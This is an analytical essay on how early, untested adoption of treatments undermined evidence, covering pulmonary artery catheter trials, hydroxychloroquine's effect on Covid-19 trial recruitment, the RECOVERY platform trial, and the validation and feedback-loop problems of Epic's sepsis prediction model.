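The pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors pass through a large vein and the right side of the heart into the artery to the lungs. It measures pressures and blood flow, which doctors use to adjust fluids and drugs. From the 1970s, a version with a small balloon let doctors insert it at the bedside. Harvey, Stevens and colleagues (2006), in *An evaluation of the clinical and cost-effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters*, describe how it then became standard in intensive care without any test of whether it helped. Doctors widely assumed that knowing more about a patient's circulation would improve survival.

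Guyatt and colleagues tried to test this assumption at two hospitals in Ontario. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* (1991) reports that they randomised only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients. They had to exclude 52 because the attending doctor felt ethically obliged to use the catheter. Eight of the 17 patients in the control group got the catheter anyway. The trial stopped early, and its result was compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

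The doctors' convictions damaged this trial through both refusals and contamination. By the dilution formula, assuming everyone assigned a catheter received one, that much contamination multiplies the required sample by about 3.6. The refusals do not explain the whole failure, because even if all 52 patients had joined, the trial would have had only 85, far too few to detect a plausible difference in deaths.

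A non-randomised study reopened the question. Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, examined 5,735 critically ill patients at five US teaching hospitals. After adjustment for other risks, patients who had the catheter in their first 24 hours had 24% higher odds of dying within 30 days. Since doctors had chosen who received it, the patients with catheters may have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed. The American society of intensive care specialists disputed the conclusions and supported continued use. In Britain, however, letters to medical journals suggested that many doctors were now uncertain, and a national research centre for intensive care proposed a trial within about a month.

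The proposal became PAC-Man, a trial in 65 British intensive care units. The table shows PAC-Man's figures, from Harvey and colleagues and *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005), alongside those of the Ontario trial.

| | Ontario, 1991 | PAC-Man, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 148 | 1,263 |
| Randomised | 33 (22%) | 1,041 (82%) |
| Excluded because the doctor would not randomise | 52 (35%) | 110 (9%) |
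| Controls who got the catheter | 8 of 17 (47%) | 24 of 522 (5%) |
| Deaths with the catheter | 10 of 16 (63%) | 346 of 506 (68%) |
| Deaths without it | 9 of 17 (53%) | 333 of 507 (66%) |

PAC-Man found no clear evidence of benefit or harm. When Harvey and colleagues pooled it with the Ontario trial and two others, the odds of death were 5% higher with the catheter, with a plausible range from 13% lower to 26% higher. They concluded that the trials refute the 24% increase that Connors and colleagues had reported. That is slightly too strong, because the range just includes 24%, but a harm of that size now looks unlikely. If the earlier finding was wrong, a misleading study made a good trial possible. This fits the cascade model, in which even weak public information can make people reconsider.

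PAC-Man shows that doctors' lost willingness to randomise can return, though the table overstates how far it did. The researchers invited 263 units, and a unit could join only if all its consultants agreed to include every eligible patient. Units whose consultants still believed in the catheter could stay out, and some did, so the 82% describes doctors who had already accepted a trial. *Wider lessons of the pulmonary artery catheter trial* (Angus and Black, 2001) reports that the share of admissions in which units had used the catheter ranged from 3% to 76%. With practice so divided, many British doctors were probably used to managing without it.

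The renewed doubt also reduced catheter use in Britain, from about 18% of intensive care admissions to about 3%, so there were fewer patients to enrol. The researchers cut their target from 5,673 patients to 1,281 and aimed to detect a difference in death rates of 10 percentage points instead of 5. Angus and Black had expected the trial to take 12 months, but enrolment ran from October 2001 to March 2004. The trial could have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points, which would matter a great deal in patients this ill.

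At least half of the doctors consulted about the trial's design would take part only if they could use other devices to measure the heart's output in the control group. Two-thirds of the units chose this option. The trial could therefore show that the catheter was dispensable, but it had too few patients without any such device to show whether measuring the heart's output helps at all. Meanwhile, the replacement devices were spreading without proper evaluation.

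PAC-Man reported 14 years after the Ontario trial and about three decades after bedside use began. Unwillingness to randomise can explain only part of this delay. Almost nine of the 14 years came after the 1996 proposal and were spent on funding, design, approvals and slow recruitment. Unwillingness is a better explanation for the years before 1996, when the Ontario trial was the only randomised trial of the catheter in general intensive care, but a much larger trial would have needed funding then too.

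### Should trials require equipoise?

The Ontario doctors thought it wrong to withhold the catheter, although no good evidence supported its use. Whether their belief should have counted against a trial depends partly on whether ethical trials need equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts. In the 2017 debate *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Spencer Hey, Alex John London and Charles Weijer defend the requirement, and Annette Rid and Franklin Miller reject it.

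The defence builds on Freedman's concept of clinical equipoise. If informed experts disagree, or the evidence does not show that one treatment is inferior, every group in the trial receives care that a competent doctor could have offered. Patients can join without sacrificing their interests, and doctors can refer them without breaking their duty of care. Requiring equipoise also prevents pointless trials, according to Hey, London and Weijer. Researchers ran 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug to reduce bleeding in surgery, although the estimate of its effect had settled after the first 12.

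Rid and Miller reply that research is a different activity from treatment. Investigators already perform procedures that don't benefit participants, such as an extra heart catheterisation to measure a trial's result. Supporters of equipoise accept this when it is scientifically necessary and the risk is reasonable, yet they would forbid briefly withholding a proven angina drug, even if the risk were no greater. Rid and Miller would instead ask whether the trial is valuable to society, whether researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can, and whether the remaining risk is justified and below an absolute limit.

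The inconsistency they point to seems real, but patients may reasonably care about more than the size of a risk. A sick person who joins a trial at her doctor's suggestion probably expects that nobody will knowingly give her inferior treatment, and the equipoise requirement protects that expectation.

If a trial required actual disagreement among clinicians, it would be ruled out once they were convinced, even without good evidence. But Freedman discounted preferences that lacked convincing evidence. Hey, London and Weijer tend towards the same view, accepting trials against placebo or sham surgery when current practice has weak support. Angus and Black similarly ask how denying a patient an established treatment of uncertain value differs from denying her a new, unproved one. On this view, the Ontario trial and a trial of bone marrow transplants were both ethical.

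Rid and Miller's approach would also permit both trials, at least on a sceptical view of the evidence. But belief still influences the result, because somebody has to estimate the risk of withholding the treatment, and a doctor who is sure that the catheter saves lives will rate that risk very high. In intensive care, where most of the patients in PAC-Man died, that estimate could easily exceed any absolute limit on risk. The approach makes more difference for milder conditions, where a short period without treatment is tolerable even if the treatment works.

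Neither position would have helped recruitment much in these cases. The transplant trials were open to patients, but most women who wanted a transplant sought one elsewhere. Ethics committees had approved PAC-Man, but doctors still refused to randomise 110 eligible patients.

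## Hydroxychloroquine: competition for patients and trials in 2020

In the breast cancer and catheter cases, early use mainly damaged trials of the treatment itself. Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, interfered with trials of other treatments too. In the spring of 2020 doctors gave it to a large share of hospital patients with Covid-19, which made patients harder to recruit for trials of other drugs. Researchers also planned far more trials of hydroxychloroquine than they needed, and the surplus divided participants among studies that were mostly too small to give a clear answer.

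### How the drug became standard treatment

In February 2020 researchers showed that chloroquine, a close chemical relative of hydroxychloroquine, could reduce coronavirus infection in laboratory cells. A report on trials in ten Chinese hospitals then suggested that it might shorten the illness, according to Scientific American's *Chloroquine Hype Is Derailing the Search for Coronavirus Treatments*. In March a French team reported that patients on hydroxychloroquine had less virus in their noses and throats, but the study was small and not randomised, and later researchers could not replicate it. The laboratory results were a weak reason to test the drug, because stopping the virus in cells took higher concentrations than malaria patients normally have free in their blood (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020).

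On 19 March President Trump spoke of "very, very encouraging early results" for hydroxychloroquine and promised to make it available almost immediately. Guests and hosts on Fox News mentioned the drug nearly 300 times between 23 March and 6 April, according to STAT, a health news site. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use in hospitals of doses that manufacturers had donated to a national stockpile. The Hospitalist reports that former FDA leaders thought this jeopardised research into whether the drug worked.

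Hospital orders for chloroquine rose by 3,000% between 1 and 17 March, before Trump endorsed the drug, so his endorsement added to demand that already existed. Undark's *Is Hydroxychloroquine Making Covid-19 Clinical Trials Harder?* points to early reports that doctors in China and South Korea were using these drugs, which were also cheap, easy to get and apparently safe. This kind of copying resembles an informational cascade.

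An estimated 42% of US hospital patients with Covid-19 received hydroxychloroquine in March 2020. *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, which covers 85 US hospitals, reports a higher share of 55% for March and April together, falling to 5% in May and June.

The first randomised evidence was weak. *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reported a trial that enrolled patients at 16 Chinese hospitals in February. About 85% of those on the drug cleared the virus within 28 days, against 81% of the controls, a difference that chance could explain. Adverse events affected 30% of patients who took the drug and 9% of those who did not. The researchers had wanted about 360 patients but stopped at 150 because China was running out of new cases.

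Stronger evidence came on 5 June, when the British RECOVERY trial stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine because it was not helping them. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced on 20 June that it was ending recruitment to its own trial, and the World Health Organization did the same on 4 July.

American doctors had largely abandoned the drug by then. If only 5% of patients received it across May and June, use must have fallen sharply before the RECOVERY trial's results came out. The FDA had issued a safety warning on 24 April, and several observational studies had found no benefit. The drug's popularity was therefore fragile, as the cascade model would predict, and lasted about two months in US hospitals. Those months mattered because researchers were trying to enroll patients in the first trials of other drugs.

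### What wide use did to trials of other drugs

At a national medical institute in Mexico City, a trained worker offered Covid-19 patients a choice of clinical trials and tried to describe each one neutrally. Many chose the hydroxychloroquine trial. Demand had used up much of Mexico's supply and the drug was available only in hospitals, so patients were eager to make sure they got it. This drew patients away from other trials. Sergio Iván Valdés-Ferrer, who was testing a dementia drug at the institute, told Scientific American that other trials open to all ages and degrees of severity were "in big trouble".

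Some patients turned down trials of other treatments because they already had hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, or expected to get it. Sung-Han Kim, who was testing HIV drugs in Seoul, struggled to enroll people because some did not want to give up chloroquine. In St. Louis, Eric Lenze had enrolled ten people in a trial of the antidepressant fluvoxamine, but three others had declined because they planned to take hydroxychloroquine. Lauren Sauer and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins met similar resistance when recruiting for a trial of the antiviral remdesivir. Undark describes a patient elsewhere who refused a remdesivir trial because he might have received a placebo and wanted what he called "Trump's drug".

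These accounts are credible, but they come from a few doctors in the spring of 2020, and only Lenze gave numbers. If hydroxychloroquine kept away three of every 13 people who would otherwise have joined a trial, recruitment would take 30% longer, but 13 people are too few to support an estimate. Despite the refusals, STAT reports that by early July an NIH trial had shown that remdesivir speeds recovery in hospital patients.

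Other researchers relaxed their eligibility rules to recruit patients. Alireza Ghaffarieh, who was testing an iron-binding medicine in Iran, had planned to exclude people taking chloroquine but dropped that rule because patients arrived already taking two or three drugs and would not stop. In Miami, Roger Alvarez was designing a trial of inhaled nitric oxide for patients who needed help with breathing. A colleague advised him to exclude anyone taking other experimental drugs, and Alvarez replied that this would leave him with no patients.

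Randomisation keeps the comparison fair even if a trial enrols patients who are taking hydroxychloroquine. The dilution formula does not apply either, since the controls are taking a different drug from the one under test. But in a small trial, chance can easily put more of these patients in one group. The two drugs may also interact, in which case the trial measures the new treatment's effect in people taking hydroxychloroquine, and few people would be taking it by the summer. Excluding these patients can also skew the sample. Prashant Malhotra, an infectious disease specialist in New York, pointed out that doctors avoid chloroquine in people with heart problems, so a trial restricted to non-users could end up with unusually many heart patients.

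### How much research went to one drug

Trials of hydroxychloroquine multiplied even faster than most Covid-19 research. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues searched the main US trial register on 8 June (*Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, 2020), and STAT analysed the register as it stood on 24 June. The table shows how much of the planned research concerned hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine.

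| What was counted | Total | On these two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials (Kouzy and colleagues) | 562 | 132 (23%) |
| Planned participants, US treatment trials (Kouzy and colleagues) | 45,942 | 13,542 (29%) |
| Planned participants, US prevention trials (Kouzy and colleagues) | 100,746 | 86,950 (86%) |
| Planned participants, all trials (STAT) | 685,000 | 237,000 (35%) |

STAT's 35% figure overstates the competition for patients. STAT counted planned participants, although 38% of the studies had not begun enrolling. When a trial tested several drugs, STAT counted its whole enrolment for each drug. RECOVERY, for example, had about 12,000 patients, but fewer than 5,000 were in its hydroxychloroquine comparison.

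Almost nine in ten of the planned US participants in trials of chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine were in prevention trials, which recruit people who are not yet ill. These trials did not take patients from studies of hospital treatments, although they may have competed with them for money and research staff. The two drugs accounted for 29% of planned participants in treatment trials, still a large share given the weak evidence for them. Crowding out was potentially much worse in prevention trials, where they accounted for 86%.

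Researchers were also slow to stop their trials. Yogendrakumar, Dewar and colleagues (2022), in *Many trials of hydroxychloroquine for SARS-CoV-2 were redundant and potentially unethical*, found 206 studies of the drug registered between February and November 2020. In November, five months after RECOVERY's result, the register still listed 135 as ongoing. Researchers had suspended 46 studies or ended them early, citing the emerging evidence for only seven and difficulty in recruiting for nine. Some of the 135 entries were probably out of date, and some studies concerned prevention or early treatment, which RECOVERY had not tested. Even so, the trials apparently continued after enthusiasm for the drug had faded. A trial is harder to stop than a doctor's prescribing because it has funding, staff and a protocol that keep it going.

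### How RECOVERY tested the drug

RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tests several treatments against one shared control group and can add or drop treatments as results come in. Horby and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. Staff at 176 British hospitals could enrol almost anyone admitted with suspected or confirmed Covid-19.
2. They recorded on a web form which of the trial's treatments the hospital had in stock and which were suitable for the patient.
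3. A computer assigned the patient by chance to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of those treatments. Usual care was twice as likely as any single treatment.
4. Staff filled in one follow-up form, when the patient died or went home or after 28 days. Researchers took further information from routine health records.
5. An independent committee reviewed the results about every two weeks, and everyone else involved remained unaware of them unless the evidence was strong enough to change treatment.

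Sharing a control group reduces the number of patients needed. Four separate trials, each with 1,000 people on a drug and 1,000 controls, would need 8,000 people. A platform trial could compare the same four drug groups with a single control group of 2,000, using 6,000 people in all, and each comparison would be more precise because its control group is twice as large. The design also removes much of the competition seen in Mexico City, because patients join one trial and random assignment, rather than a drug's reputation, determines their treatment.

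Official advice in Britain pushed patients towards the RECOVERY trial. On 25 March, the UK drug regulator, the MHRA, said in *Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine not licensed for coronavirus (COVID-19) treatment* (2020) that people should use these drugs for Covid-19 only within a clinical trial. RECOVERY began recruiting for its hydroxychloroquine comparison that day, three days before the FDA's emergency authorisation. In *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a letter to doctors dated 3 April, the UK Chief Medical Officers strongly discouraged unlicensed treatments outside a trial wherever patients could join one, calling such use "a wasted opportunity to create information that will benefit others". They left the final decision to individual doctors.

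About 15% of all Covid-19 patients in UK hospitals joined RECOVERY during this period. Only 12 of the 3,140 controls with follow-up data, or 0.4%, received hydroxychloroquine. If 55% had taken it, the same share as among American hospital patients in March and April, the trial would have needed about five times as many people, by the dilution formula. The official advice presumably helped to keep controls from receiving the drug, but Britain also had a single national health service that treated the trial as a priority.

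By 5 June, the RECOVERY trial had assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual care group had died. The plausible range was from 3% fewer deaths with the drug to 23% more, so a worthwhile benefit was very unlikely. Patients on hydroxychloroquine also stayed in hospital longer, a median of 16 days compared with 13. The trial did not test the drug for prevention or for people who were ill at home.

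In the United States, researchers later pooled eight randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine in hospital patients, with 770 participants in total. One NIH trial accounted for 479 of them, so the other seven averaged about 40 each. Seven of the eight trials had ended early. The researchers had identified 19 trials, but only these eight met the criteria and agreed to share their data. The pooled results suggested no benefit but could not exclude a fall in the death rate of 2 percentage points, whereas RECOVERY's range excluded a fall of even one point.

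At the 85 US hospitals in the registry, 5,167 people received the drug between March and August, more than three times as many as RECOVERY needed. If those hospitals had assigned the drug at random, they alone could have found out whether it worked. RECOVERY was also cheap. Martin Landray, one of its leaders, told STAT that the coordinating centre ran it on a grant of about $2.5 million, although hospitals had costs of their own.

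### Duplication, poor design and size

*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) found that poor design was a more common problem than duplication among 500 Covid-19 trials that started in the first half of 2020. It classed a trial as potentially redundant only if an earlier one matched it in phase, purpose, patients, treatment regimen, comparison group and main outcome. Nineteen trials, or 4.1%, met this definition, and only four of them tested hydroxychloroquine. Of the later-stage trials, 56.2% failed on design.

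The 4.1% depends heavily on how a duplicate is defined. A further 63 trials differed from an earlier one only in their main outcome, and sometimes the difference was as slight as measuring the time until death instead of the death rate. When Hutchinson and colleagues ignored the comparison group and the main outcome, 81.9% of trials resembled an earlier one. They treat the two percentages as lower and upper bounds. Neither measures competition, because trials can compete for patients without being duplicates. Two trials of hydroxychloroquine at different doses would both count as original under the strict definition, but they could be trying to recruit the same patients in the same city.

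The finding about design is also less serious than it looks. Of the 118 trials that failed, 110 were not double-blind, so patients or researchers could know who was getting the drug. RECOVERY was not blinded either and would have failed the same test. Blinding matters a great deal when the outcome is how ill a patient feels, but much less when the outcome is death. Kouzy and colleagues found that the disappearance of symptoms was a main outcome in 38% of randomised Covid-19 trials.

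Small size was probably a more serious fault, and the design criteria did not include it. A trial needs about 2,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 20%. The median planned enrolment in the sample of 500 trials was 180. Small trials can be useful if researchers agree on outcomes and combine their data, as the eight American teams eventually did, but few researchers had arranged this in advance.

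Many small trials of one drug also produce false hope. Suppose that all 132 randomised trials counted by Kouzy and colleagues finished, and that the drug did nothing. At the usual statistical threshold, each trial would have a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit by luck, so about three would find one, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 96%. Kouzy and colleagues warned that such a result could lead to wide use of an ineffective and possibly dangerous treatment, which would start the cycle again.

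Hutchinson and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that trials competed for patients. They judged that 22.6% of the 500 trials had failed to recruit enough people or had taken too long to do so. The rate was 30% for trials with a US site and 18% for the rest, and the researchers suggest that competition within a fragmented health system may explain the difference. But case numbers also fell in some places, as they had for Tang and colleagues in China, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of falling case numbers from that of competition.

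A better defence of the hydroxychloroquine trials is that somebody had to run them, because once millions of people wanted the drug, even a clear negative result was valuable. Ole Søgaard, a Danish infectious disease doctor, told Scientific American that ruling it out would allow researchers to shut down many trials and replace them with something they believed in. Ruanne Barnabas of the University of Washington told BuzzFeed News that she began a prevention trial partly because India was already using the drug for prevention without robust evidence.

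This defence justifies a few large trials, not 132. Søgaard himself thought a rapid international effort might have settled some of the questions weeks earlier. Early use of hydroxychloroquine had made trials of it more necessary, but researchers and the bodies that funded and approved the trials decided how many to run and how large to make them.

### Hasty evidence against the drug

Premature claims that hydroxychloroquine was dangerous also damaged the trials. On 22 May *The Lancet* published an observational study, apparently of 96,032 patients on six continents, that linked the drug to heart rhythm problems and death. White, Watson and colleagues (2020) report in *COVID-19 prevention and treatment* that British and French regulators immediately called for a pause in trials, and the World Health Organization suspended recruitment to its hydroxychloroquine group. The study's data were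 almost certainly fabricated, and *The Lancet* retracted it within two weeks.

RECOVERY kept recruiting because its monitoring committee had better evidence than the paper provided. In an emergency review, the committee examined the trial's own results, which by then included more than 1,500 patients on the drug, and found no reason to stop. The trial produced its result on the drug less than two weeks later. A short pause was understandable for trials that had no such data, since a reported increase in deaths is hard to ignore. For trials with an independent committee, asking it to review the data would have been safer and more informative than an instruction to stop.

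Trials of prevention and early treatment fared worse. In *Moving fast but going slow*, Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) counted at least 16 planned or active trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for people recently exposed to the virus. Several, including one in Asia and one in New York City, ended because of observational studies (honest ones as well as the retracted paper), the publicity around those studies and changes in official guidance. In Britain, *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports that regulators closed the drug's arm of a trial in high-risk patients outside hospital, leaving too few hospital admissions and deaths to detect an effect.

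As with bone marrow transplants, trials also lost participants when opinion turned against the treatment, so some of the missing evidence on hydroxychloroquine cannot be blamed on early use. It is plausible that an obscure drug would never have attracted so much hostile attention, but regulators still had a choice about how to respond.

### Whether a better treatment came late

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that RECOVERY tested alongside hydroxychloroquine, is the best candidate for a treatment that was delayed. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 22.9% of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone died within 28 days, against 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, deaths were 36% lower after adjustment for age. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* reports that deaths were 18% lower among those receiving oxygen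 without a ventilator. Patients who needed neither did not benefit and may have been harmed.

STAT found seven studies of dexamethasone with 13,600 patients, of whom 12,000 were in RECOVERY. The other six had about 1,600 places, compared with a planned 237,000 in studies of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. Without RECOVERY, researchers would presumably have learned much later that dexamethasone saves lives. But this does not show that hydroxychloroquine caused the neglect of dexamethasone. Steroids such as dexamethasone suppress the immune system, and researchers may have been wary of using them against a new infection whatever else was available.

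Hydroxychloroquine took up places within RECOVERY itself. If the trial had left it out, about a fifth of the 1,561 patients assigned to it, or some 300, would have received dexamethasone instead, assuming they were eligible for all four drugs the trial was testing at first. That is about 15% of the final dexamethasone group, so the result might have come a few weeks sooner, which could have saved many lives. Still, those places went to properly testing a drug that doctors around the world were already using, and the hydroxychloroquine result was valuable in itself.

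There is even less evidence that hydroxychloroquine delayed other treatments. STAT reported that ivermectin and favipiravir went unstudied because hydroxychloroquine used up so many volunteers, but neither drug was one of the two treatments that trials had by then shown to work. The trials that reported refusals in April were testing drugs of unknown value, and slowing the trial of a useless drug only delays its rejection. Hydroxychloroquine therefore easily meets the first step of the claim about early adoption. It partly meets the second, since wide use made at least some trials harder to fill or interpret. The third step remains unproven, because no better treatment has been shown to have come late as a result.

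Hydroxychloroquine fell out of use once a better treatment was available. *Trends in COVID-19 cases and clinical management* shows that in US veterans' hospitals, its use fell from 55% of Covid-19 inpatients in March 2020 to under 1% in August, while use of dexamethasone rose from 4% to 52%.

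## Sepsis alerts: how a deployed warning changes the data used to judge it

Hundreds of US hospitals had switched on one sepsis alert before independent researchers had tested it properly. Such alerts can change the outcome data used to judge them, because the tests and treatment that follow a warning affect patients' medical records. Hydroxychloroquine, by contrast, made patients harder to recruit but did not change how researchers counted deaths.

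### What an alert model does

Sepsis, the harmful reaction to infection that early goal-directed therapy was meant to treat, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, intensive care doctor Tom Valley explains that the symptoms are vague, so doctors can struggle to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Alerts are meant to save lives by getting treatment started a few hours sooner.

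The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical records software sold by Epic Systems, which serves 54% of US patients. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses information from a patient's record, including any antibiotics, to produce a risk score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

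Three measures show how well such a model performs:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right.
- The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and chance gives 0.5.

Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity but usually also raises the share of alerts that are false. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing models. But a model with a high area under the curve can still produce mostly false alerts, because most hospital patients never develop sepsis.

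### The first Epic model

Epic released the model in 2018. The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although its scores reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of the stays that reached the threshold involved sepsis.

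In most of the 843 sepsis cases that the model flagged, doctors had already treated the patient promptly. Only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find one such patient.

Epic had reported much better results, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researchers also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins, which matters because a warning is of little use once doctors have recognised it.

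Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing directly. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and recalculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-offs:

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
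| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model could therefore appear to predict sepsis when it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected it. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

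Leakage does not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because records also contain less information early in a stay. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so more than half of its drop might have occurred anyway. The last cut-off is also strict, since a doctor may order fluids or a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. When the researchers excluded only scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the Epic model's area under the curve was 0.55, which is still poor for a tool meant to give early warning.

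Results from one hospital may not apply to others. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

A recent meta-analysis suggests that the Michigan result was fairly typical. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average area under the curve of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

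### The second Epic model

Epic's reply has some merit. Epic released a new version of its model in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past records. The new model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

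The new model also did well before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, with an area under the curve between 0.80 and 0.90. Kamran and colleagues had found a weakness at this stage, so this is a real improvement.

But these figures treat each stay as a single prediction, whereas staff receive repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each high score within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between per-stay and per-prediction performance at three hospitals near Boston. The area under the curve was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used the standard version of the model, and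 tuning it would probably have improved the results.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model. The first test across several health systems came out in February 2026, so wide use again came before independent evidence. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both models silently, recording their scores without showing them to staff. This was "not feasible" because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers instead collected data after the new model had gone live, while the old one ran silently.

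Early adoption had therefore ruled out the best available comparison, at least at these four health systems. The substitute may also have favoured the new model, because only its alerts could influence which patients staff tested and treated. Any such bias is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the new model was running silently at the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, and its area under the curve per stay was still within the range that Wong and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, since the patients and the model version differed.

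### How a correct alert comes to look false

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a useful model can become a "victim of its own success". For a sepsis alert, the process would run as follows:

1. The model gives a high score to a patient who is on the way to developing sepsis, and staff receive an alert.
2. They give antibiotics and fluids earlier than they otherwise would have.
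3. The treatment works, and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis.
4. The record now contains an alert and no sepsis, so anyone checking the model's accuracy counts a false alarm.
5. If developers train the next model on these records without allowing for the treatment, it learns that patients like this one are at low risk. It gives them lower scores, and staff may no longer receive a warning in time.

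A false alert can also end up being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and a score of organ function had worsened at around the same time. A false alert may prompt staff to order the culture and the antibiotics. If the patient's organ function has worsened for some other reason, the patient will then meet this definition of sepsis.

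Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without alerts. The model flags 60 of them, along with 240 patients who would not develop it. Its true sensitivity is 60%, and 20% of its 300 alerts are correct. The table shows how well the model would appear to perform in the records if treatment prevented sepsis in 30 of the 60, if testing and treatment caused 30 of the 240 to be wrongly recorded as having sepsis, or if both happened.

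| Effect of the alerts | Recorded cases | Recorded cases with an alert | Apparent sensitivity | Alerts that appear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| 30 cases prevented | 70 | 30 | 43% | 10% |
| 30 false cases added | 130 | 90 | 69% | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |

An alert that prevents 30 cases of sepsis looks much worse than one that staff ignore, and one that only leads to unnecessary antibiotics looks better than both. When an alert has both effects, they can cancel out, so that neither is visible in the totals.

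Wong and colleagues recognised that alerts might have inflated their results. They were reassured because the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch to the new model, and because that model replaced an existing alert. Both arguments are reasonable, but the last row of the table shows that a stable rate can hide two opposite errors. Staff had already been responding to the old model, so the earlier rate was not a clean baseline either. The health systems tuned the new model on past records, which may have included the old model's effects too.

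### Simulations of the feedback

Nobody appears to have measured how much sepsis alerts have distorted real hospital records, so the evidence on the size of the distortion comes from simulations. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used data on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on predictions. The simulations varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked.

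They held sensitivity at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome who get no alert. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining on the altered records. It also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when developers created it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

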